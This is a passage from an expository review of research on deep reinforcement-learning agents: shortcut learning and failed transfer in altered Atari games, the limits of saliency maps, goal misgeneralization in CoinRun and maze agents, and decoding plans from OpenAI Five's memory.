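Here M and M′ are the player's scores on the original and altered game, and R and R′ are the random player's. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. PPO's margin over random play therefore falls from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%. The change is −10% for IMPALA and +55% for people.

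People played less well than these percentages suggest. On the altered Pong they averaged −12.2, and PPO's −15 is within the margin of error of that average. They were weak players to begin with and had more room to improve. They also always played the variation last, after nearly half an hour of play, and could keep learning during their 15 minutes with it, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. Some of the human gain is probably due to practice. But practice can't account for the agents' losses, such as PPO mostly failing to cross a road where nothing moved after it had mastered one full of moving cars.

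Individual failures also need careful interpretation. In another version of Freeway, where the cars stop at the edge of the screen, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39, so the effect of stationary cars evidently depends on where they are. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching enemies, collecting fruit or reaching the young kangaroo at the top of the screen. The agents had learned to earn points by fighting, and when the enemies were removed, they did not switch to another source of points. This is a different kind of failure from losing track of a red paddle, since the agent may still be able to do everything it learned to do.

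Blüml and colleagues tried several agents that saw objects instead of pixels. One, a PPO agent, received only masks marking where the objects were. Recolouring the paddle and ball in Breakout hardly affected its score (259 to 256), which is unsurprising because the masks contain no colour. In the altered Pong, its score fell from 19 to 12, a much smaller loss than ordinary PPO's. But it scored zero on Freeway with stopped cars, and in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze its score dropped from 4,227 to 548.

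SCoBots performed best, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15 variations. These agents choose actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on properties of the objects. The tree has no procedure for simulating future moves, so its success is partial evidence against the claim that skills cannot transfer without a plan. The evidence is only partial because some of the variations changed colours that the tree never received as input.

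It is unclear why IMPALA did relatively well. The researchers suggest that its network architecture matters more than the learning algorithm, but according to their appendix, their own PPO agents used the same type of image encoder. They also mention how IMPALA collects its data. None of the agents in the study had a world model or searched through possible moves, so the study did not test whether planning would have helped.

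The newest altered-game tests are in *JAXtari* (October 2026), for which Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch instead of editing the memory of the originals. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games generally scored lower on altered versions, and rarely higher. The research group overlaps with the one behind the 2025 study, so this is not an independent replication, but it does show that the drops are not a side effect of editing the emulator's memory. Delfosse and colleagues also report that small implementation details, or a different random number generator, are enough to stop a policy from transferring between two independent simulators of the same game.

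### What Pong agents look at

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can learn to return the ball by watching the ball, the opponent's paddle, or both, and as long as the opponent keeps moving this way, you can't tell from the score which it relies on.

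Researchers have separated these possibilities by hiding the opponent and by freezing it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that a DQN agent which easily beat the normal opponent could not return the ball once the opponent was invisible. Blüml and colleagues kept the opponent visible but froze it whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This should help the agent, because a paddle that stops tracking the ball is easier to beat, but PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15.

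In both tests the ball stayed visible and obeyed the same physics, so a policy that depended only on the ball and the agent's own paddle would have played as well as before. The opponent's paddle must therefore have been influencing the agent's moves. It had become a shortcut, like the green lamp over the correct door in the previous section.

The experiments don't show exactly how the agent used the opponent's paddle. The researchers think the agent used it to estimate the ball's height. But when the opponent was invisible, the agent may also have failed because the whole image was unfamiliar. The frozen opponent is better evidence, since each object looks normal and only the relation between them has changed. A more specific test would shift the opponent's paddle by a set distance and check whether the agent's paddle misses the ball by a corresponding distance. That would show what information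 the agent takes from the opponent's paddle. IMPALA's performance dropped only slightly, so the shortcut is not inevitable.

### How researchers make a heat map

One might expect a saliency map to have exposed the shortcut. In the blurring method, which Greydanus and colleagues introduced, the program takes each location (i, j) in turn and makes a copy I′ of the screen image I with a small patch around that point blurred. It runs the network on both images and compares the scores that the network assigns to the possible actions. If π(I) is the list of these scores, the saliency of the location is

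S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Suppose the network gives "up", "down" and "stay" scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The differences are 1.0, −0.5 and 0, so the saliency is ½(1 + 0.25) = 0.625. Blurring a patch of background changes only the "down" score, to 1.1, so the saliency is 0.005. Repeating this across the screen gives a map on which the ball is bright and the background is dark. Applying the same procedure to the value estimate gives a second map, which shows the areas that affect how much reward the agent expects.

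On the Pong agents' maps, all three moving objects were bright: the ball and both paddles. An agent that used the opponent to locate the ball could produce much the same map as one that followed the ball and aimed past its opponent, though an observer would naturally assume the latter. The map can show that both paddles affect the agent's output, but it cannot show what information the network takes from each area or how it combines that information.

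In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had been using such maps. They surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps. Some claims were impossible to test. For example, one paper stated that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would prove this wrong.

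Atrey and colleagues proposed that researchers state such claims in a fixed form: a set of objects is salient, therefore the agent has learned a particular representation, which results in a particular behaviour. Their main example is a well-known claim about Breakout. Good agents often knock a tunnel through one side of the brick wall, so the ball gets behind the wall and destroys many bricks from above. The tunnel tends to be bright on saliency maps, and people have concluded that the agent aims for it. In the proposed form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, therefore the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and so it moves the paddle to send the ball there.

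If the agent recognises tunnels, the bright area should follow the tunnel to a new position. The researchers tested this with an editable copy of Breakout. They mirrored the brick pattern, then mirrored the ball and paddle along with it, and in a further experiment shifted the bricks sideways in steps. The bright area did not reliably follow the tunnel. Even when the whole scene was mirrored, with the ball, paddle and tunnel in the same positions relative to one another, the pattern of brightness was different. Something other than the tunnel must have contributed to the original brightness.

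The result refutes the general claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are. But a mirrored board is unfamiliar to the agent, so it may still aim at tunnels on the side where it usually digs them. Atrey and colleagues also measured changes in saliency here, which don't show where the agent sends the ball. They concluded that saliency maps are better for finding hypotheses than for confirming them. That seems right, and their method shows how a hypothesis could be confirmed.

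### Why poor transfer makes explanation harder

Many explanations of a decision involve a "what if". A driver who says she braked because a child was near the road implies that she would have kept going if the road had been clear. This explains her braking only if her behaviour in the imagined situation would follow from the same habits as in the real one.

An explanation of a brittle agent's move may not predict what the agent would do if the game were altered. Suppose that the Amidar agent turns right at a junction, and an engineer explains that it did so because the segment on the right was still unfilled. This implies that if the segment had already been filled, the agent would have gone elsewhere for points. But experiments by Witty and colleagues suggest that it might stop moving altogether. The engineer's prediction would then be wrong. The accurate statement, "if the segment had been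 filled, the agent would have stood still", describes how the network reacts to an unfamiliar board and does little to explain why the agent turned right.

Saliency maps have the same weakness, because each point on the map shows how the network's output would change if that patch of the screen were blurred. No real Atari game produces a screen with one blurred patch, and Atrey and colleagues point out that the network's output may not be well defined for such images. A bright spot can mean that the agent uses the object there, or that the blur itself disrupted the network. Editing the game avoids impossible images, but it can still produce game states unlike any the agent has encountered. Changing a network's activations carries a similar risk, and the Sokoban researchers found that their larger edits made the agent act at random.

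Poor transfer and poor explanation are therefore linked in practice, though neither implies the other. The more situations an agent handles sensibly, the more "what if" questions about it have informative answers.

### Training on varied games

Defenders of these agents can reply that they were trained to raise the expected return on one game, not to transfer to altered versions of it. In ordinary Pong, a policy that tracks the opponent can earn as much as one that tracks the ball, so training does not favour tracking the ball. People come to the experiment with years of experience of balls, roads and ladders, while the agent has seen only one game. On this view, the altered games reveal a limit of the training, and an agent trained on varied games would do better.

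Witty and colleagues found some support for this. They had agents take up to 50 random actions at the start of each training game, which exposed them to a wider range of positions but no new boards or rules. These agents earned almost twice as much reward as the original agent on every type of altered board, and when they took over from a human player partway through a game. When the researchers shifted an enemy along its path, these agents did almost as well as one trained on exactly that change. Extra training without added variety did not help, and agents that had trained for less time transferred slightly better.

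Varied training is not always enough, though. In another experiment by Kansky and colleagues, the colour of each brick in Breakout determined whether it was worth +1 or −1, and the penalty bricks appeared in random places during training. The test put all the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. A3C showed no preference for the good side, even though colour had been the only reliable cue to a brick's value during training. The Schema Network aimed for the good side, but the difference in scores is not large given how much they varied between games.

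Later benchmarks such as CoinRun (2019) and Procgen (2020) generate new levels automatically, so that an agent cannot rely on memorising one layout. Rewritten Atari games make training on varied games faster as well. On JAXtari, PPO completes 100 million training steps on a single graphics processor in under an hour from pixels, and in under 17 minutes from lists of objects. Researchers can therefore find a shortcut that an agent uses, change the game to remove it, and retrain the agent on the same day. But the published drops in performance come from agents trained only on the original games, so they do not measure how well retraining on altered games works.

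Varied training is also limited because it discourages a shortcut only if it makes that shortcut unreliable. Training against opponents that sometimes freeze would teach a Pong agent not to depend on the opponent's paddle, but varying the background colour would not, because the link between paddle and ball would remain. Designers have to guess which cues an agent might pick up, and they can miss one. CoinRun's levels, for example, differed in layout, but the coin was always at the far end, and agents learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin.

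## CoinRun and maze agents: what the policy is heading for

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game designed to test whether agents can handle levels they did not train on. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right, past saws, moving enemies and lava, any of which can kill it. The coin is the only reward. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

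An agent that finishes new CoinRun levels has learned something that carries over between layouts. But its score doesn't show whether it is heading for the coin, the wall behind it or the end of the level, because all three are in the same place. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by looking inside the networks and by moving the coin, and have run similar experiments with cheese in a maze.

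### Objects inside a CoinRun network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The network has no memory. It receives one small image, with the character's velocity painted into a corner, and outputs action probabilities and a value estimate. Since the coin is the only reward, the value estimate is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level, discounted at γ = 0.999.

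To learn more than a saliency map of the pixels could tell them, Hilton and colleagues started from a layer in the middle of the network and calculated how much each activation there contributed to the value estimate. If a_i are the layer's activations for an image and F is the rest of the network, the contribution of activation i is

a_i · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a_i (αa) dα

The method scales the whole layer up from zero to its actual level and adds up the effect of activation i along the way. The contributions of all the activations sum exactly to the difference between the value estimate and what the network would output if the layer were all zeros.

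The researchers then grouped the layer's channels that tended to contribute together, and looked at which parts of the screen most activated each group. One group responded to saws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to the agent itself or enemies moving right. These groups helped explain odd behaviour. For example, the value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin group.

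The researchers tested whether labels like "saw" were correct by editing the network. For a group with direction v in activation space, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received h − v(v·h)/‖v‖² instead of h, which removes the component of h along v. If the "saw" label is right, an agent without that group should run into saws and otherwise play as before. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each network failed, by cause.

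| Network | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw group removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy group removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The predictions were right, and the damage was specific but incomplete. When the researchers made the saws invisible in the game itself, the original network hit them in 32.2% of levels, more often than the edited network hit visible saws, so the edited network must have had some other way of detecting them.

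Hilton and colleagues found that agents trained on more levels had more interpretable features. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers rated how many of each network's features they could interpret. With 100 training levels, the agents finished 63% of new levels, and the raters could interpret 20% of the features on average. These figures rose to 97% and 68% with 10,000 levels, and to 99% and 84% with 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each level lasted.

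This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the readable features were about objects. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven". The ratings were subjective, the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Still, the trend is consistent with the link between poor transfer and poor explanation in Atari agents.

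### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

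The agent ignored the coin more completely than its score suggests, because an agent running right will bump into many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the standard agent did not seek out the coin and kept going after passing it.

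Unlike the Atari agents that stood still when their game changed, the CoinRun agent could still cross a level after the change, but it used that skill wrongly. An agent can therefore keep a skill without using it correctly, whereas the critics treat transfer as something an agent either has or lacks.

An agent that heads for the end of the level could be heading for the end wall or simply moving right. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. Yet its value estimate was typically highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no measurable difference to that estimate. The agent's policy and value function had therefore come to depend on different cues, and neither was the coin. Anyone who explained the agent's behaviour from its value estimate would have expected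 it to stop at the wall.

Hilton and colleagues found a coin detector that raised the value estimate. This doesn't conflict with the other group's results, because the two groups used different networks and slightly different versions of the game. Hilton and colleagues also pointed out that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the estimate by 2%, a network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both give the same estimate on ordinary levels.

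### Which goal an agent learns

Going right is a shortcut, like watching the opponent's paddle in Pong, and the original training levels do not penalise it. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere.

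Maze agents can need more varied training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. The agents went to the corner wherever the cheese was, until about 10% of training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In a similar task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, it was enough to place the cheese away from the dish in 1% of training mazes.

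Their explanation is that ignoring rare exceptions barely lowers the agent's average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the goals differ on only a fraction α of levels, a policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. At α = 0.01, any training method that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return may settle on the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead chose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return on that level. An agent that runs to an empty corner has high regret on that level, so it gets more levels like it. With exceptions in 1% of the mazes, every version of this method fixed the problem. The method is less dependable when the best possible return is hard to estimate. In a game where the agent collects keys to open chests, one version did worse than ordinary training.

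It is also hard to guess which cue an agent will prefer when several predict the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In a much larger experiment, described in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, gave some agents a second goal after the first, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Both groups used convolutional networks and PPO, so the preference must depend on finer details, perhaps on how the objects look.

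The agents' choices in the Brown and Young experiment were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the other pairs. Features of an agent's first goal also continued to attract it after it was trained on a second goal.

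Brown and Young could predict such preferences from an agent's training history, using a model with ten variables, one for each colour or shape. When they fitted the model only to agents with a single goal, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. This explanation is useful because it covers situations the agent has not met, but it predicts only which object the agent will reach, not the path it will take. The researchers also trained each agent only once and used one type of network, so the scores may not carry over to other training runs or networks.

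### Steering an agent through a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. This network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze.

When the cheese was not in the top-right corner, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two split at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.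 The agent tended to go to the cheese when it was close.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. By eye, Mini and colleagues picked out 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test them, they replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. We wouldn't expect 100% in the first case, because moving the cheese doesn't always change the best move at that square. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

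They then tried to steer the agent by writing a false location into the network. In one of the 11 channels, they set a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this across all squares, they removed the cheese and calculated

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t)

where π_i is the probability that the agent takes the correct action at step i of the direct path to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

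These figures are per-step averages, not rates of arrival. An agent with a 0.647 chance of taking the right action at each of ten steps has only a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target, although it may get there after a detour. Steering worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

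Mini and colleagues also recorded the layer's activations with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from the activations as the agent moved through the maze. The agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese and often behaved as if it were not there. Adding the difference had no effect. A similar edit could draw the agent to the top-right corner, but reversing that edit did not drive it away. The edits therefore gave the researchers only partial control over the agent's goals.

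### Destination and route

The maze experiments provide good evidence that the network represents a destination and acts on it, but they do not show that it represents the actions that lead there, as a plan would.

Part of the problem is that the mazes have no loops, so only one direct path joins any two squares, and the destination determines the route. An edit that changes the destination therefore changes the agent's whole path, whether or not the network represents any of the steps in between. The researchers also kept the edit in place at every step, so the agent could have chosen each move afresh, using the false location each time.

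The cheese's location alone does not determine which way the agent should go. If the cheese is to the north-east, the only corridor that leads there may start by going west. The agent solves mazes it has never seen, so it can't be looking up moves in a table like the one in the corridor example. It might use a rough rule, such as taking the corridor that points most directly at the cheese. Or its 15 convolutional layers, each of which combines information from neighbouring squares, might spread a signal from the cheese along the open corridors until it reaches the agent. The agent would then only have to move towards the signal, and its look-ahead depth could be large even though the network never represented a list of moves.

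The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when the path to it was longer, even at the same straight-line distance, so the walls seem to affect its choice. But the straight-line distance also helped predict the choice, and an agent that worked out complete routes should not need it. These results are weak evidence for or against the agent working out complete routes, because the two distances are correlated and the straight-line distance had little or no effect in several of the other networks.

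Goal-directed behaviour does not show that an agent plans, either. Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical test of whether pursuit of a goal explains an agent's path better than fixed reactions to the square in front of it. On scripted paths through a 20 × 20 grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to mostly random paths. The test distinguishes a wrong goal from a loss of skill, but an agent that looked up each move in a table would pass it too. In CoinRun, an agent may not even need a destination, because it can finish the level by moving right and dodging whatever is on the screen.

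A direct test would use a maze with a loop, so that two equally long routes lead to the same cheese. Researchers would show that the agent represents a route if they could find activations that predict which route it will take, and edit them to make it switch routes without changing its destination. A simpler test would show how far ahead the agent's decisions reach by blocking a corridor twenty steps ahead and checking whether its next move changes. Researchers have since found representations of routes in a network that plays Sokoban, where a box can often reach its target in more than one way.

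## OpenAI Five and ForageWorld: reading the future from the agent's memory

The maze network in the previous section had no memory and saw the whole maze at once. In Dota 2, and in a simulated wilderness called ForageWorld, an agent sees only part of its surroundings and has to act for thousands of steps. A lasting plan would have to be stored in the hidden state of its recurrent network. In both games, researchers trained decoders to predict an agent's future from its hidden state and took the decoders' success as evidence of planning, although a correct prediction can have other explanations.

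### How OpenAI Five played

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight from bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Teams collect gold and destroy each other's towers and other buildings. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a structure in the enemy's base.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five as five copies of a single network, one for each hero. The network had about 159 million parameters, most of them in a recurrent layer of 4,096 units, and each copy had its own hidden state. Its input was about 16,000 numbers describing what its team could see, rather than pixels. At each step it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. Hand-written scripts bought items and decided which abilities to improve, so people supplied part of the long-term strategy.

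The network trained for ten months with PPO, mostly against its latest version and sometimes against older ones. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The teams chose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

OpenAI Five used search before a game began, while the teams took turns picking heroes. A separate program stored the network's estimated chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups, then worked through the opponent's possible replies to find the pick that gave the highest estimated chance of winning against the strongest replies. Once play started, the network chose its actions without search.

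### A fourteen-minute horizon from two-second pieces

The main Dota 2 paper, by Berner and colleagues, confirms the figures in the first section. It also lists a final discount horizon of 840 seconds (14 minutes) and a gradient window of 16 steps (about two seconds).

The horizon reached 14 minutes only at the end of training. It started at 60 seconds, and the engineers lengthened it as the agent improved. The table shows how much the longer horizon changes the weight of distant rewards. Rerun is a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019.

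| Horizon | Where OpenAI used it | Weight of a reward 1 minute away | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | OpenAI Five, at first | 0.37 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 180 seconds | Rerun, at first | 0.72 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 360 seconds | Rerun, at the end | 0.85 | 0.0006 |
| 840 seconds | OpenAI Five, at the end | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 1 hour | An experiment that rewarded only winning | 0.98 | 0.47 |

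To learn from rewards far beyond the gradient window, the agent relied on its value estimates. After an action at step t, the training program calculated

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

and made the action more likely if A_t was positive. Each δ is the error that temporal-difference learning corrects. With λ = 0.95, the weights fall to about a third after 20 steps, so the program judged an action mainly by the next few seconds. Suppose that a hero sets off towards an undefended tower a minute away. It earns nothing for the tower yet, but if this was a better move than expected, the value estimate rises within seconds and the program reinforces the decision. The value estimate has learned to rise in such situations because rewards for towers followed them in earlier games.

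Winning was worth 5 points, but the designers also added many smaller rewards. Destroying a tower was worth between 2.25 and 4.5 points, each unit of gold 0.006, and the death of the agent's own hero −1. Two-thirds of the reward for a building arrived gradually as it lost health. An agent could therefore make a lot of progress by pursuing rewards seconds or minutes away, so its victories don't prove that it learned from the eventual win or loss.

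Two experiments test this more directly. In the first, Berner and colleagues rewarded an agent only for winning or losing and set the horizon to an hour. It learned far more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155. On the same scale, random play scores 0, a hand-written program scores about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scores 254. A gap of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games, so the agent was much better than the program but much worse than OpenAI Five. It played the opening worse than the end of the game, as we'd expect if the signal from the result is weaker for earlier moves.

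In the second, they took a skilled agent with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the starting agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains got smaller. This is good evidence that the agent could learn from rewards several minutes away. However, Rerun, which had a six-minute horizon, won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so that level of play did not require a fourteen-minute horizon.

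At one stage, the agents did behave as the critics would predict. All five heroes gathered in one part of the map and fought whoever came, which brought rewards sooner but gave up resources elsewhere. In response, the engineers assigned heroes to different areas during training and penalised them for leaving. A later experiment suggested that this had made little difference, so the agents might have stopped grouping together without it.

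### Decoding the next attack

*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* looked for plans in the agent's hidden state, because a long discount horizon doesn't show that an agent looks far ahead. Its decoders, which are small multilayer neural networks, use one hero's hidden state at a single moment to predict what will happen later in the game. Some predict whether the hero will attack a particular enemy tower or reach a certain part of the map. Others predict gold, kills, deaths, the winner, or whether the enemy will destroy one of the agent's buildings.

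To train a decoder for an event, the researchers gave each step t the label

y_t = max(γ · y_(t+1), x_t)

where x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before the event, γ one step earlier and γ^T at T steps earlier. This γ belongs to the decoder, not the agent, and equals 1 − 1/900. The label is therefore 0.78 thirty seconds before a tower falls, 0.47 ninety seconds before and 0.007 ten minutes before.

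The training system processed games in 34-second slices, so it often had to label a step before anyone knew whether the tower would fall. It then used the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice, discounted back to that step. If that prediction was 0.5, the label 100 steps earlier was 0.5 × 0.895, or about 0.45. This is the same bootstrapping used to train a value function.

Training the decoders barely affected the agent. According to Berner and colleagues, only the win predictor passed gradients back into the main network, and those gradients had a very small weight. The information that the other decoders extracted had therefore formed while the network learned to play.

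The researchers used 4,000 games to choose the cut-off above which a decoder's output counted as a prediction that something would happen, then tested the decoders on 1,000 games of the agent against itself. Predictions of the team's own objectives were most accurate from about the 10,000th version of the network onwards, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last version, the 56,000th. The decoders could also predict correctly further ahead with later versions.

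In the first game of the match against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the decoders were also predicting an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which came 29 seconds later. The paper concludes that the agent planned objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

### Other explanations for a correct forecast

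Berner and colleagues ask whether an agent plans to attack a tower or just deals as much damage as it can over the next few seconds. The decoders would probably predict the attack either way. If five heroes are walking towards a weakened tower with no defenders nearby, a spectator could predict from the positions alone that the tower will fall.

A decoder can succeed without having found a plan. The agent's hidden state also helped to predict which of the agent's buildings the enemy would attack, which the agent doesn't decide. The enemy in these tests was a version of the same network, so the agent might have predicted the attack by working out what it would do in the enemy's place, or it might have recognised the kind of situation that leads to an attack. Neither would be a plan of its own, and the decoders may have relied on the same kinds of information to predict the agent's own attacks.

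The comparison between versions shows that training made the hidden state more informative about the future. This doesn't establish that the agent plans, because a better player needs better forecasts whether or not it plans. The comparison lacks a decoder trained on the observations alone, like the baseline Bush and colleagues used for their Sokoban probes. That baseline matters more here because a decoder with several layers can infer much about the future on its own.

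The range of 30 to 90 seconds also depends on the decoder's design. The decoder's discount has a horizon of 900 steps, or two minutes, so the label for a tower that will fall in ten minutes is almost the same as for one that will never fall. The cut-off limits the range further. If it were 0.5, an accurate decoder would first predict an event about 83 seconds in advance. The decoders would miss any plans that reach much further, and the range might look much the same even if the agent had no plans at all.

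The decoders' predictions sometimes dropped partway through an attack. In the first game against OG, two of OpenAI Five's heroes began attacking a tower, and the decoders predicted that they would help destroy it. The prediction fell to zero when enemy heroes chased them away. Berner and colleagues describe this as a change of plan, but a forecast that didn't reflect any plan would also have changed when the defenders arrived.

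The network picks a new action 7.5 times a second, partly at random. The paper suggests that the network's memory is one of the few things that could keep its actions consistent for a minute, which is an argument that it stores a plan there. But the game also provides some consistency, because a hero that has walked halfway to a tower is closer to it, and attacking it is a better option than it was at the start.

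To test whether the agent acts on the information the decoders extract, researchers could edit the hidden states so that the decoders predict an attack on a different tower, then check whether the heroes change direction. Neither paper reports such an experiment. The 30-to-90-second result is therefore weak evidence that the agent's memory contains a plan, though it is good evidence that the memory contains information about the near future.

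### New versions of the game and unfamiliar opponents

During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, the publisher of Dota 2 released three major versions of the game, with new items, new abilities and an altered map. OpenAI also kept adding inputs and actions to the agent. Training a new agent each time would have been too expensive, so the engineers modified the existing network. They called this procedure surgery and did it more than twenty times.

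To add an input, OpenAI extended the input weight matrix W to [W 0]. The new input was multiplied by zero, so the network initially played exactly as before. Further training could then increase the new weights if the input proved useful. New versions of the game needed less care because the old policy usually played well enough under the new rules to adapt smoothly. OpenAI Five moved to the version used against OG only eight days before the match.

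Unlike the Atari agents whose scores collapsed after a small change, OpenAI Five kept learning after each change, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Its skill could also be fragile. When the engineers suddenly gave the network control of "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero, it used the action badly. It then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped significantly. Introducing the action gradually avoided this. Rerun, which trained only on the final version of the game, became a stronger player than OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the computing power, so carrying old skills forward evidently had disadvantages.

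New human opponents were a tougher test because they could look for weaknesses. OpenAI reported in 2018 that an early agent that beat scripted programs got confused against humans. It began to win only after the engineers randomised the heroes' health, speed and other properties in training. When one tester found a way to beat a later one-on-one version consistently, the engineers added more randomisation, and his method stopped working.

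Professional teams beat the full five-hero system several times in August 2018. Earlier in training, the agent had favoured large group fights over gathering resources. It could win in under 20 minutes if the fights went well, but an opponent who avoided early fights could build up an advantage that the agent could not overcome. These losses often took more than 45 minutes. The agent later learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind.

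After the OG match, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, and without them the rate is 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. Berner and colleagues do not describe the winners' tactics, so it is unclear whether anyone found a weakness that others could have exploited reliably. An agent that had only memorised reactions to its own style of play would be unlikely to win this often. But the games used the rules and heroes it had trained with, so they are little evidence of how it would respond to altered rules.

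### Foraging in a new world every time

ForageWorld offers a cleaner test of memory than Dota 2, because it has a single agent and a new map in every episode. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built it to study artificial agents with methods from research on animals. The world is a grid of 96 × 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. The agent needs to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. Cows live in scattered patches that run low as the agent eats, so it has to move on and come back later.

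At each step, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half their maximum. The reward falls by 0.2 for each one that is below half. Episodes can last up to 100,000 steps, but most end earlier because the agent dies.

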